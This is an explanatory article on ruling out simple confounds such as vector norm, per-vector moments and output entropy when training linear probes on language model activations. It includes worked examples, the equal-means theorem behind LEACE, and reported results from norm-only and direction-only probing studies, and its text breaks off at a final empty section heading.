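# Ruling out simple confounds when probing language model activations: vector length, matched moments and output entropy

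## What a probe reads, and how a simple statistic can explain its success

A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property of a text from the numbers inside a neural network. Researchers feed a language model many labelled examples, record its internal state for each, and train the classifier to predict the label from that state alone. In *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review of the method, Belinkov (2021) traces it to work from 2015 that predicted grammatical and semantic properties from word embeddings, which assign one fixed vector to each word. Researchers have since probed for parts of speech, the truth of a statement and many other properties.

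A probe can do well even if the model doesn't represent the property, because two groups of examples usually differ in more than their label. For example, if the internal vectors for true statements happen to be longer than those for false ones, a probe can separate the statements by vector length alone. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar problem with truth probes. Some failed on negated statements, which led other researchers to suspect that the probes had found features that only correlate with truth in the training data.

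### Activations and linear probes

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carry one vector per token through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running vector the residual stream. Each layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back in, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the token's original embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. The last step, the unembedding, turns the final vector into a score for each possible next token.

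The vector at one layer for one token is an *activation*, written $h$, with coordinates $h_1, \dots, h_d$. The dimension $d$ is in the hundreds in small models and can reach the tens of thousands in large ones.

A *linear probe* scores an activation by a weighted sum of its coordinates. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, use the standard form:

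$$p = \text{sigmoid}(w \cdot \tilde{h} + b)$$

The sigmoid maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, so $p$ can serve as a probability. Training chooses the weights $w$ and the offset $b$ while the language model stays frozen. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026) uses a cruder method that needs no training. It sets $w$ to the average activation of successful attempts at a problem minus the average activation of failed ones.

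The tilde on $\tilde{h}$ marks standardisation, in which the researcher subtracts each coordinate's average over the training examples and divides by its standard deviation. *Cosine Misleads* (2026), a study of models that handle both images and text, treats this step as essential because without it the lengths of the vectors dominate the fitting procedure and the probe's accuracy reflects scale more than content. Standardising applies the same reversible rescaling to every example, so any difference in length between the classes remains in the data and could still explain the probe's success.

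A probe can separate facts a model learned early from facts it learned late. In *Fresh in Memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) fine-tuned a small Llama model on batches of facts in a known order, with random aliases in place of real people's names. They trained a probe on some aliases and tested it on others, and it distinguished the earliest batch from the latest more than 90% of the time.

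### Accuracy and AUROC

Accuracy is the share of examples that the probe labels correctly. It works well for early and late facts, because the two classes are the same size and guessing gives 50%, but it misleads when the classes are unequal. In the data of Mehrafarin and Konstas, only 17% of one model's activations belonged to the positive class on average, so a probe that always answered *negative* would be right about 83% of the time.

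They therefore report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the chance that a randomly drawn positive example gets a higher score than a randomly drawn negative one. Suppose two late facts, the positives, score 0.9 and 0.6, and two early facts score 0.7 and 0.2. The late fact scores higher in three of the four possible late–early pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. A perfect ranking gives 1 and random scoring gives 0.5, whatever the sizes of the classes.

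A high score on held-out examples shows that the property is *decodable*, meaning that a classifier can recover it from the activation. The model *uses* the property only if changing it inside the activation changes the model's output. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found mismatches in both directions in image models. Probes could count objects accurately from some final-layer activations that had no effect on the model's answer, but recovered little from some middle-layer activations that did affect it.

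### What counts as a confound

Neuroscientists faced the same problem when they trained classifiers on brain scans, and *Language Models as Models of Language* (Millière, 2024) describes probing as inspired by their methods. The most useful definition of a confound comes from neuroscience, in *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data* (Snoek, Miletić and Scholte, 2018): a variable that is not of primary interest, correlates with the target (the thing to be predicted), and is encoded in the data. Their example is a classifier that predicts a person's gender from a structural brain scan. Men's intracranial volume is about 15% larger on average, so the classifier can succeed using overall size alone, although the researcher wanted to learn about differences in particular regions.

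Suppose, for the early-versus-late probe, that late facts produce longer activations. Length then correlates with the label, and the data encode it because it can be computed from $h$. But length does not interest a researcher who wants to know whether activations carry a record of training order as such.

That last condition depends on the question. As Snoek and colleagues put it, "one researcher's signal is another researcher's confound". Substance abuse is a confound for a study that decodes schizophrenia from grey matter, and the reverse is true for a study that decodes substance abuse. Someone who only wants to detect recently learned facts may have no confound at all, if length predicts recency and continues to do so wherever the detector is used.

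Some confounds are too complex to capture in a single number. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) gives the example of a probe for grammatical category that relies on word identity, which works because most words belong to one category most of the time. The rival explanations below are simpler, because researchers can check them by using a fixed formula to turn each activation or output into a number or a comparison.

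### Magnitude

The most obvious possible confound is the activation's size. Two rough measures of size are the *norm*, which is the activation's length as a vector, and its largest coordinate. The *per-vector moments* describe how a single activation's $d$ coordinates spread out. For the vector $(3, -1, 2, 0)$, the values are as follows.

| Statistic | Formula | Value for (3, −1, 2, 0) |
|---|---|---|
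| Norm | $\lVert h \rVert = \sqrt{\sum_i h_i^2}$ | $\sqrt{14} \approx 3.74$ |
| Maximum | $\max_i h_i$ | 3 |
| Mean | $m = \frac{1}{d}\sum_i h_i$ | 1 |
| Variance | $s^2 = \frac{1}{d}\sum_i (h_i - m)^2$ | 2.5 |
| Skewness | $\frac{1}{d}\sum_i \left(\frac{h_i - m}{s}\right)^3$ | 0 |
| Kurtosis | $\frac{1}{d}\sum_i \left(\frac{h_i - m}{s}\right)^4$ | 1.36 |

The standard deviation $s$ is the square root of the variance. Skewness measures how asymmetrically the coordinates are distributed around their mean, and kurtosis rises when a few coordinates lie far from it.

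These statistics overlap. Expanding the square in the formula for the variance gives $s^2 = \frac{1}{d}\sum_i h_i^2 - m^2$, and rearranging gives

$$\lVert h \rVert^2 = d\,(m^2 + s^2).$$

For the example, $4 \times (1 + 2.5) = 14$, as expected. The norm therefore adds no information once the mean and standard deviation are known. Krasheninnikov and colleagues list six activation statistics as possible confounds (the norm, the maximum and four moments), and by this identity one of the six is redundant. When the mean is close to zero, the norm is roughly $\sqrt{d}$ times the standard deviation, so the two are nearly the same measurement.

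The norm does not determine the mean or the variance. The vector $(\sqrt{14}, 0, 0, 0)$ has the same norm as $(3, -1, 2, 0)$, but its mean is about 0.94 rather than 1 and its variance is about 2.63 rather than 2.5. A rotation turns one vector into the other. Rotations preserve lengths and angles but can change the mean, variance, maximum and higher moments. Elhage and colleagues argue, in a simplified account that leaves out the model's normalisation steps, that the coordinate axes of the residual stream are arbitrary, because one could rotate the whole stream and adjust the layers to match without changing the model's behaviour. On that view, the norm is a property of the activation itself, while a per-vector mean or kurtosis depends partly on the choice of axes.

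### Direction

*A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (Aparin and Gaintseva, 2026) splits an activation $h$ into its norm, $r = \lVert h \rVert$, and its direction, $u = h / r$. A *norm-only probe* is a classifier that receives only $r$.

Cosine similarity compares the directions of two activations:

$$\cos(h, h') = \frac{h \cdot h'}{\lVert h \rVert \, \lVert h' \rVert}$$

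The cosine similarity of two activation vectors is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. A researcher can average it over pairs from the same class and over pairs from different classes. If the same-class average is much higher, the classes form separate clusters by direction. Principal component analysis finds the axes along which the activations vary most. The first component is the unit vector $v$ that maximises the variance of $v \cdot h$ over all examples, and plotting the examples along it shows whether the largest source of variation already separates the classes.

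A linear probe always works by projecting onto a direction, $w$, so finding that two classes point in different directions does not discredit it. The worry is a coarse difference, such as topic or phrasing, that is large enough to dominate the variation and explain the probe's success. A clean result on these checks is also only weak evidence in the probe's favor. Mehrafarin and Konstas found that the average activations of their two classes, computed question by question, lay close together, and their probes still reached a mean AUROC of 0.84 on one model.

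### Output confidence

A model may be more confident about facts it learned recently. If its activations reflect that confidence, a probe trained to detect recency could be detecting confidence instead.

To measure confidence, start from the scores that the unembedding produces, called *logits*: one number $z_k$ for each token $k$ in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns them into probabilities, $p_k = e^{z_k} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$. Three summaries are common:

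$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k, \qquad p_{\max} = \max_k p_k, \qquad L = \log \sum_k e^{z_k}$$

$H$ is the *output entropy*, which is low when the model puts most of its probability on a few tokens. With three tokens and natural logarithms, probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 give an entropy of 0.39, and an even split gives 1.10. The second summary, $p_{\max}$, is the *max softmax*, the largest probability the model assigns to any token. Distributions with the same max softmax can have different entropies. For example, probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 give an entropy of 0.69, while 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 give 1.04.

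The *logsumexp*, $L$, equals the largest logit minus $\log p_{\max}$. Adding 5 to every logit raises $L$ by 5 but leaves every probability unchanged. Logsumexp can therefore differ between two classes whose output probabilities are identical, and a check on entropy and max softmax would miss this difference.

### Moments of a vector and moments of a class

"Mean" has two senses here, and confusing them invalidates the argument about which checks rule out which confounds. The per-vector mean $m$ is a single number, the average of the $d$ coordinates of one activation. The *class mean* is a vector with $d$ coordinates, the average of the activations for all the examples in a class. Variance can likewise refer to the spread of coordinates within one activation or the spread of one coordinate across many examples.

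Suppose every early fact produced the activation $(3, -1, 2, 0)$ and every late fact produced the same four numbers in reverse, $(0, 2, -1, 3)$. None of the formulas in the table depends on the order of the coordinates, so the two classes have the same norm, maximum and four moments. But their class means are far apart, with a cosine similarity of −0.29, and a linear probe with weights $(1, -1, 1, -1)$ scores every early fact 6 and every late fact −6. A probe can therefore use the difference between class means even when these per-vector statistics are equal.

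Activations can also differ in length between classes when the class means are equal. Let the early activations be $(1, 0)$ and $(-1, 0)$ in equal numbers, and the late ones $(3, 0)$ and $(-3, 0)$ in equal numbers. Both class means are zero, but every late activation is three times as long as every early one.

### Shuffled labels and control tasks

Two older checks on probes test whether a probe can get its score by memorising, so they don't rule out simple confounds, though they look as if they should.

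In the simpler check, the researcher assigns the labels *early* and *late* to the training examples at random, retrains the probe and tests it on held-out examples. Random labels leave nothing general to learn, so accuracy above chance points to a leak between training and test data or to luck. Krasheninnikov and colleagues ran this test and got 50% accuracy.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, made a harder version for properties of words. To test a probe that predicts parts of speech, they gave each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags at random and kept that tag wherever the word occurred, in both training and test data. A probe can do well on this control task only by memorising each word's tag. They defined *selectivity* as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. On the language model ELMo, a linear probe scored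 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on random ones, a selectivity of 26.0. A small neural network with one hidden layer scored almost the same on real tags, 97.3%, but it could memorise much more and scored 92.8% on random ones, a selectivity of only 4.5.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the best possible solver of a control task is a lookup table, which makes the task unlike natural language, where a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb. A control task also measures little when no test word occurs in the training data, as in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), because memorised words cannot help the probe. The same holds for a recency probe tested on new aliases.

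Neither check rules out a confound like length. If every late activation has a norm above 10 and every early one a norm below 10, a probe that only applies a threshold to the norm gets 100% on the real labels. It falls to about 50% on shuffled labels, because shuffling removes the relationship between label and length along with every other relationship. Its selectivity is about 50 points, which would look excellent. Millière writes that control tasks help to separate real linguistic structure from "spurious cues". That is right for cues that a probe has to memorise word by word, but control tasks don't rule out a cue that varies systematically with the true label.

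Brain-imaging researchers have faced this problem. In *Decoding the future from past experience*, a classifier trained on scans of the visual cortex predicted participants' responses in a prediction task. When the labels were randomly reassigned 10,000 times, its average accuracy fell to 50% before the participants' training and 49.8% after it. But participants also gave more correct answers after training, which could have affected the comparison. The shuffles did not test for this, so the researchers ran a separate analysis on correct trials alone.

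## Theory: when a linear probe can read length or confidence

A linear probe cannot compute an activation's length directly, because length depends on the square of every coordinate and the probe only takes a weighted sum of the coordinates. Doubling an activation doubles its score before the offset is added, so a positive score rises and a negative one falls. Whether length can explain a linear probe's success therefore depends on how the activations are arranged, and in some arrangements the probe can read almost nothing about length.

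### Length and a shared direction

Write an activation as its norm times its direction, $h = r u$. Its score, leaving out the offset, is

$$w \cdot h = r\,(w \cdot u).$$

If every activation has about the same positive cosine similarity with some direction, a probe can set $w$ to that direction. The factor $w \cdot u$ is then nearly constant, so the score is roughly proportional to length.

For example, let the early facts have activations $(4, 3)$ and $(4, -3)$, which have length 5, and the late facts $(8, 6)$ and $(8, -6)$, which have length 10. The two classes point in the same directions and differ only in length. But projecting onto the first axis gives 4 for every early fact and 8 for every late one, so a cut at 6 classifies them all correctly. Centring the data doesn't prevent this, because subtracting the overall average $(6, 0)$ moves the scores to −2 and 2 and the cut to 0.

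In the next example, the directions are spread evenly around zero. The early facts are $(5, 0)$, $(-5, 0)$, $(0, 5)$ and $(0, -5)$, and the late facts are the same four vectors doubled, so both class means are zero. Along the first axis, the early facts score 5, −5, 0 and 0, and the late facts score 10, −10, 0 and 0. Counting ties as half, a late fact outscores an early one in half of the pairs, so the AUROC is 0.5. No other choice of $w$ does better, because each class contains the negative of every activation in it.

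One formula covers both cases. Suppose direction is unrelated to length and has the same distribution in both classes, with average $\bar u$. Each class mean is then the class's average length times $\bar u$, so

$$\mu_{\text{late}} - \mu_{\text{early}} = (\bar r_{\text{late}} - \bar r_{\text{early}})\,\bar u.$$

In the first example, $\bar u = (0.8, 0)$ and the gap in length is 5, so the difference is $(4, 0)$. In the second, $\bar u$ is zero, so the difference is also zero.

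In a large model, a linear probe can read vector length even if the activations share only a weak common direction. With 4,096 dimensions, the cosine similarity between a random direction and a fixed axis is typically about 0.016 in size ($1/\sqrt{4096}$). Suppose the activations' cosine similarity with some axis averages 0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.016. Activations of length 5 then have projections of about 0.50 ± 0.08 onto that axis, and those of length 10 have projections of about 1.00 ± 0.16. If the scatter is roughly normal, a threshold of 0.67 classifies 98% of them correctly.

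Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, derive a similar decomposition for any feature that has one fixed direction $d_f$ in every context:

$$h = \alpha\, d_f + \eta, \qquad \eta \perp d_f.$$

Projecting onto $d_f$ gives the magnitude $\alpha$, which can vary between contexts. But $\alpha$ is the strength of only one component, and the remainder $\eta$ also contributes to the norm. For example, the vectors $(4, 3)$ and $(4, 6)$ both project to 4 on the first axis, although their lengths are 5 and about 7.2. Projecting onto a shared direction therefore reveals a difference in length only if the vectors also differ in their component along that direction.

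The next section gives evidence on whether real activations share a direction. Length also has to vary to be a confound, and how much it varies depends on the model. Aparin and Gaintseva measured the standard deviation of the norm at the last prompt token, divided by its mean, in seven models. Llama and Qwen models had fairly uniform norms at middle and later layers. Gemma's norms varied much more at most layers, which they suggest may be due to where that model places its normalisation layers. Variation alone doesn't make length a confound, and probes given only the norm stayed near chance on the four datasets they tested.

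### The equal-means theorem

In both small examples, the probe could use length exactly when the class means differed. *LEACE* (2023), a paper on removing a chosen concept from a model's activations, proves the general result. Every class has the same mean activation if and only if no predictor of the form $b + Wh$ achieves a lower expected loss than the best constant predictor, for any loss that is convex in the prediction. Both conditions are equivalent to every coordinate of $h$ having zero covariance with the label.

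A loss is convex if the loss at the average of several predictions is never greater than the average of their losses. Squared error and the logistic loss that researchers normally use to train probes are both convex, but the number of mistakes is not.

To prove one direction, we replace each prediction with the average prediction for its class. Because the loss is convex, this cannot increase the expected loss. Because the predictor is linear, the average prediction for a class is $b + W\mu$, where $\mu$ is the class mean. If the class means are equal, this average is the same for every class, so the new prediction is constant. Every linear predictor therefore does no better than some constant one.

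For the other direction, suppose the means differ and start the probe at the best constant prediction, with $w = 0$ and $p$ equal to the share $\pi$ of positive examples. The gradient of the logistic loss with respect to $w$ at that point is

$$-\pi(1 - \pi)(\mu_1 - \mu_0),$$

where $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ are the means of the positive and negative classes. This is not zero, so a small step along the difference in means reduces the loss. In the first example above, with late facts as positives, the gradient is $-\tfrac14 (4, 0) = (-1, 0)$. The first step of training therefore moves $w$ along the axis that carries length. A probe that uses the difference between class means as its weights, with no training, fails even more plainly when the means are equal, because its weight vector is zero.

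*LEACE* uses the theorem to derive a method that makes the class means equal with the smallest possible average change to the activations. The paper tests the method on short biographies encoded by BERT, an older language model, with gender as the concept to remove. Afterwards, logistic regression could predict gender no better than chance, while the accuracy of a classifier for the person's profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%.

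The guarantee covers only linear predictors. In the evenly spread example, a small neural network could learn $h_1^2 + h_2^2$, which is 25 for every early fact and 100 for every late one. The guarantee also covers only the examples used to compute the means. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that means that are equal in that sample may differ in new data.

### Why a confound needs a name

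Two classes can have the same per-vector moments but different class means, as in the previous section's example of the same four numbers in reverse order. A probe can therefore still use the difference in class means to separate the classes after a check equalises the norm, the maximum and the moments. The check rules out explanations that depend on those quantities.

A test that equalises the class means in every coordinate could not distinguish a genuine representation from an artefact. By the theorem, it would reduce any linear probe trained with a convex loss to a constant, whether the classes originally differed in length, topic or the property of interest.

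By the same reasoning, every linear probe that beats a constant predictor on a convex loss has found a shift in the mean, so it is not enough to object that a probe "only found a shift in the mean". The critic must also say which variable produces the shift, such as the norm, the output entropy or the prompt length. The researcher can then measure that variable and test whether it explains the result.

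Once a confound has a name, it also gives a number to beat. He and colleagues work out the case of two binary variables. They study hospitals that share numerical encodings of medical images for one diagnosis and want to hide another attribute of the patient, but the algebra applies equally to probes. Suppose 80% of late facts and 20% of early facts have long activations, and the rest have short ones. Someone who knows only whether an activation is long or short can reach an AUROC of

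$$\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\,(0.8 - 0.2) = 0.80.$$

If long versus short were the only information about training order in the activations, no probe could score above 0.80. A probe that scores 0.90 must therefore use something else, but a score below 0.80, such as 0.75, does not show that a probe uses only length.

Removing a named confound is harder than measuring it when it correlates with the label. Suppose there are as many early facts as late ones, with the same percentages, so that 80% of long activations and 20% of short ones come from late facts. A researcher edits the activations until long and short ones have the same mean among the late facts, $m_L$, and the same mean among the early facts, $m_E$. Across the whole dataset, the two means still differ:

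$$(0.8\,m_L + 0.2\,m_E) - (0.2\,m_L + 0.8\,m_E) = 0.6\,(m_L - m_E).$$

A linear probe can therefore still predict length overall, through the label. Preventing this requires setting $m_L = m_E$, which also stops linear probes from predicting the label. He et al. prove that this conflict is general. If two binary labels A and B are associated, any edit that stops linear probes from predicting A, both overall and within each class of B, also removes all linear signal for B.

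They also found the problem in real data, using four vision models and 85 pairs of attributes of celebrity faces. After LEACE equalised the mean activations of faces with and without one attribute, probes on all four models could still detect that attribute among faces that shared the other. Overall tests and tests within groups differed more when the two attributes were more strongly associated. Erasing length across the whole dataset would therefore probably remove some of the recency probe's signal for training order and leave some trace of length within each class.

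### Above-chance accuracy with equal means

The theorem is about loss, and accuracy can behave differently. Suppose again that directions are spread evenly around zero, but now in many dimensions. The scores along any fixed $w$ are close to normally distributed around 0, with a standard deviation proportional to the activation's length. If late activations are three times as long as early ones, we can scale $w$ so that the early scores have a standard deviation of 1 and the late scores have a standard deviation of 3.

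A probe that labels every value above 1 as late correctly classifies about 84.1% of early facts and 36.9% of late facts. With classes of equal size, its accuracy is 60.5%, even though both classes have mean 0. Moving the cut to about 1.57 raises accuracy to 62.1%, the maximum for a single threshold. A rule that labels both tails as late would reach about 74%, but a linear probe cannot express it.

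The AUROC stays at exactly 0.5. Both distributions are symmetric around 0, so a random late score is equally likely to be above or below a random early score. Accuracy rises above chance because the cut lies to one side of the centre, and the wider distribution has more examples beyond it. With the labels reversed, the same cut would give an accuracy of 39.5%.

Standard training would not find such a cut. When the class means are equal, the logistic loss is lowest at $w = 0$, and He and colleagues point out that a probe fitted to the optimum of a strictly convex loss then gives every example the same score. Its AUROC on the training data must therefore be 0.5.

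This argument requires a *strictly* convex loss. Support vector machines use the hinge loss, which is convex but has straight segments. Suppose the early scores are 1 and −1, the late scores are 3 and −3, and the classifier computes $0.2x - 0.4$, with positive values meaning late. It gets three of the four right (75%), yet its average hinge loss is 1, the same as for a classifier that always outputs 0, so the loss alone does not favour either. Support vector machines usually add a penalty on large weights, which would favour the constant classifier, but a finite sample almost never has exactly equal means, and small chance differences can shift the fitted threshold to one side. Differences in variance have caused this kind of problem in brain imaging, where linear classifiers are standard.

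Reporting AUROC instead of accuracy removes the problem only when the scores are symmetric. For example, if every early fact scores 0, while three-quarters of late facts score 1 and the rest score −3, both means are 0. The AUROC is still 0.75, and a threshold of 0.5 labels 87.5% of a balanced dataset correctly. He et al. make the general point that a linear score can be informative under AUROC even when the class means are equal. The theorem limits only what a probe learns by minimising a convex loss, so a direction chosen another way can still separate the classes.

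### Normalisation and output entropy

Length and confidence are separate confounds by definition, but the architecture of a transformer connects them. Before the unembedding turns the last activation into logits, a normalisation step rescales it. In GPT-2 and many other models this step is LayerNorm:

$$\text{LN}(h) = \frac{h - m}{\sqrt{s^2 + \varepsilon}} \odot \gamma + \beta$$

Here $m$ and $s$ are the per-vector mean and standard deviation defined in the previous section, $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned vectors, and $\odot$ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. Llama models use a variant called RMSNorm, which divides by $\lVert h \rVert / \sqrt{d}$ without subtracting the mean.

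If the whole final activation doubles in length, the divisor doubles too, and the logits stay almost exactly the same. A longer final activation therefore does not in itself make the output more or less confident. The effect depends on the direction of the extra length. The unembedding barely responds to some directions, so a component along one of them adds almost nothing to the logits directly. But it increases the divisor, which shrinks every other component and therefore the logits.

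Suppose a final activation is $(1, 0)$, the unembedding ignores the second axis, and the logits for three tokens are 4, 2 and 0. Adding $\sqrt{3}$ along the ignored axis gives $(1, \sqrt{3})$, which is twice as long. Under RMSNorm the logits fall to 2, 1 and 0.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Final activation | (1, 0) | (1, √3) |
| Norm | 1 | 2 |
| Logits | 4, 2, 0 | 2, 1, 0 |
| Max softmax | 0.87 | 0.67 |
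| Output entropy (nats) | 0.44 | 0.83 |

The ranking of the tokens does not change, so the model makes the same prediction with less confidence.

Some individual neurons in language models work this way. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, studied *entropy neurons*. Earlier researchers had noticed these neurons in the last layer because they had large output weights but little direct effect on the logits. GPT-2 Small's activations have 768 coordinates, and its unembedding maps about a dozen directions in that space to nearly zero. The entropy neurons write almost entirely into those directions.

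To test the mechanism, they replaced a neuron's value with its average over many texts and measured the change in the model's loss. They did this once with LayerNorm's divisor free to adjust and once with it held at its original value. For 100 randomly chosen neurons, the two measurements did not differ significantly. For six entropy neurons, holding the divisor fixed removed a substantial part of the effect, and in some cases nearly all of it. They found similar neurons in Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and LLaMA2 7B.

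One entropy neuron had a particularly large effect on repeated text. When GPT-2 Small reads the same 100-token passage twice, it predicts the second copy with high confidence. Holding that neuron at or below its average value from the first copy reduced the entropy of the model's predictions on the second copy by up to 70%, so the neuron had been making the model less confident.

Later studies support the mechanism and show its limits. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 models to use a fixed divisor instead of one that depends on the activation. In the resulting GPT-2 Medium, replacing the three strongest entropy neurons with their averages no longer affected the loss. Average output entropy fell from 2.86 to 2.53, but Baroni and colleagues thought the loss of these neurons had too small an effect to explain the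 whole increase in confidence. *INTRYGUE* (2026) reports that disabling 30 entropy neurons lowered output entropy on a question-answering dataset in three models, while disabling 50 random neurons in the same layer barely changed it.

Entropy neurons do more than adjust confidence, however. *Context Copying Modulation* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2025) found that they also suppress copying from the prompt. Nor do they account for all differences in confidence. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) compared base models with versions trained further to follow instructions, which are known to differ in confidence, and found largely the same entropy neurons in both, so these neurons could not explain the difference. Stolfo and colleagues also describe other neurons that change entropy by raising or lowering the logits of common tokens without relying on the divisor. Two classes can therefore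 differ in entropy without differing in norm, so norm and entropy need separate checks.

### When a linear probe can read confidence

Entropy is a nonlinear function of the logits, so the equal-means theorem applies to it much as it does to length. Suppose there are two possible answers, A and B, and the model is confident on late facts, with logits of $(2, -2)$ or $(-2, 2)$ depending on the answer, and unsure on early ones, with $(0.5, -0.5)$ or $(-0.5, 0.5)$. The entropies are very different, at about 0.09 and 0.58 nats. But if each answer is correct half the time, both classes have mean logits of zero, and a linear probe trained on the logits learns nothing. If A is always the answer, the means are $(2, -2)$ and $(0.5, -0.5)$, and the probe separates the classes easily. Confidence is therefore a more serious rival explanation for a linear probe on a dataset with one dominant answer than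 on one whose answers vary widely.

An entropy neuron, by contrast, contributes along the same direction whichever token the model favours. In the table above, a probe with weights $(0, 1)$ would give the less confident activation a score of $\sqrt{3}$ and the more confident one a score of 0. If early facts activate such a neuron more than late facts do, the class means differ along its direction, and a linear probe can use that difference even when the answers vary.

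This works only for a probe on the model's final activations, because the entropy neurons in these studies are in the last layer and a middle-layer activation does not yet include their output. An earlier activation can still carry information that the model later uses to compute its confidence. But a correlation between a middle layer's norm and output entropy would need another explanation.

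## Separating length from direction

To test whether a probe depends on length, a researcher can train one classifier on only the length of each activation and another on only its direction. If length explains the probe's success, the length classifier should do well and the direction classifier should fail.

### Three probes on the same examples

Aparin and Gaintseva train three linear probes on the same labels. The raw probe receives the activation $h$, the unit-length probe receives only the direction $u$ of $h$, and the norm-only probe receives only the norm $r$ of $h$.

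Two examples from earlier sections show the extreme outcomes. In the first, the early facts are $(4, 3)$ and $(4, -3)$ and the late facts are $(8, 6)$ and $(8, -6)$. Dividing by length turns both classes into $(0.8, 0.6)$ and $(0.8, -0.6)$, so the unit-length probe is at chance, while the norm-only probe separates lengths of 5 and 10 perfectly. In the second, every early fact is $(3, -1, 2, 0)$ and every late fact is $(0, 2, -1, 3)$. The lengths are equal, so the norm-only probe is at chance, while the unit-length probe separates the classes perfectly.

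If the unit-length and norm-only probes both succeed, length and direction each predict the label, and the test does not show which of them the raw probe uses.

The researcher has to scale the activations before centring them. Centring first, by subtracting the overall average $(6, 0)$, turns the activations in the first example into $(-2, \pm 3)$ for early facts and $(2, \pm 6)$ for late ones. Scaling these to length 1 leaves the first coordinate negative for every early fact and positive for every late one. A probe could therefore still separate the classes, even though they originally differed only in length.

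A linear norm-only probe can also miss a difference in length, because it can only apply a single threshold to length. Suppose every early activation has length 10, and half of the late ones have length 5 and the other half 15. Length determines the class, but the probe's AUROC is 0.5. Plotting the length distribution of each class, or giving the classifier several length bins, would reveal the difference.

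### Four concepts in seven models

Aparin and Gaintseva ran the test on four Llama models, two Qwen2.5 models and Gemma 2 9B, ranging from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. They used four datasets: TruthfulQA for truthfulness, CivilComments for toxicity, and SST-2 and IMDB for positive or negative sentiment. The table averages their accuracies over the seven models.

| Dataset | Raw | Unit length | Norm only | Norm-only range |
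|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 73.6% | 73.7% | 54.0% | 50.5–57.9% |
| SST-2 | 88.1% | 88.1% | 50.3% | 45.2–53.4% |
| CivilComments | 79.0% | 78.9% | 51.3% | 46.6–56.8% |
| IMDB | 84.9% | 84.8% | 52.2% | 47.9–55.1% |

The raw and unit-length probes never differed by more than 0.9 percentage points in the 28 combinations of model and dataset. The unit-length probe was better in 10 of them, worse in 13 and equal in 5, so discarding length did not consistently make the probe worse. The accuracy curves for the two probes also nearly overlapped across layers.

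This is good evidence that these probes don't need length. It is slightly weaker evidence that length carries no information, because the norm-only probe was above 50% on TruthfulQA in all seven models. Its best result there was 57.9%, on Qwen2.5 7B, where the raw probe reached only 70.1%.

Gemma is the most informative case because its norms vary so much. At the layer three-quarters of the way through the model, the standard deviation of the norm at the last prompt token averaged 53% of its mean, compared with 6–9% in the other six models. Gemma's norm-only probes still scored between 46.6% and 51.7%, although this much variation could easily have made the norm a confound.

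Those figures for variation cover only the last token of each prompt. When Aparin and Gaintseva pooled all the prompt tokens, the standard deviation rose to between 100% and 479% of the mean, because typical lengths differ by position. In Llama and Qwen models, the first token can have a disproportionately long activation. A probe could therefore use length to tell two classes apart if one had more activations from early positions.

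Steering means changing a model's activations during generation to push its output towards a concept. In one steering experiment, the strongest setting increased perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, 152-fold. Making the activations 20% longer reduced that increase to 84-fold, with little change in the steering's effect on the concept.

### Probing with noise

Klubička and Kelleher (2022), in *Probing with Noise*, used random noise in an earlier version of the test. They destroyed either the length or the direction of each vector and retrained the probe on what remained. They destroyed direction by replacing the vector with a random one of the same length, and length by rescaling the vector to a random length while keeping its direction.

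They applied this to BERT and to GloVe, which learns one fixed vector per word from how often words occur together. For each sentence, they averaged the vectors of its words. They trained the probe, a small neural network, 50 times for each condition on ten tasks. They counted a score as above chance only if its 99% confidence interval did not overlap those of the random baselines.

The table gives the AUROC for the tasks on which they concluded that the norm carried information.

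| Embedding | Task | Full vector | Random length | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | Sentence length, in six bins | 0.948 | 0.938 | 0.548 |
| GloVe | Sequence of top-level phrases | 0.951 | 0.944 | 0.533 |
| GloVe | Depth of the syntax tree | 0.780 | 0.769 | 0.514 |
| GloVe | Which of 1,000 words occurs | 0.997 | 0.994 | 0.504 |
| BERT | Whether two adjacent words are swapped | 0.938 | 0.937 | 0.556 |
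| BERT | Whether a noun or verb has been replaced | 0.640 | 0.640 | 0.527 |
| BERT | Sequence of top-level phrases | 0.956 | 0.955 | 0.509 |

Vector length carried no detectable information about tense or the grammatical number of the subject or object in either model. In every row of the table, the probe did almost as well on vectors with random lengths as on the full vectors, so most of the information in length was also in direction.

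The last column probably understates how well the norm predicts the label. In BERT, the correlation between the norm and the label for swapped words was −0.32. If the two classes are the same size and their norms are roughly normally distributed with equal spread, a classifier that receives only the norm would reach an AUROC of about 0.69. Klubička and Kelleher's probe reached 0.556, perhaps because it had to recover the length from 768 coordinates of noise. The norm-only probe avoids this problem because it takes the length as input.

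### Length at several layers

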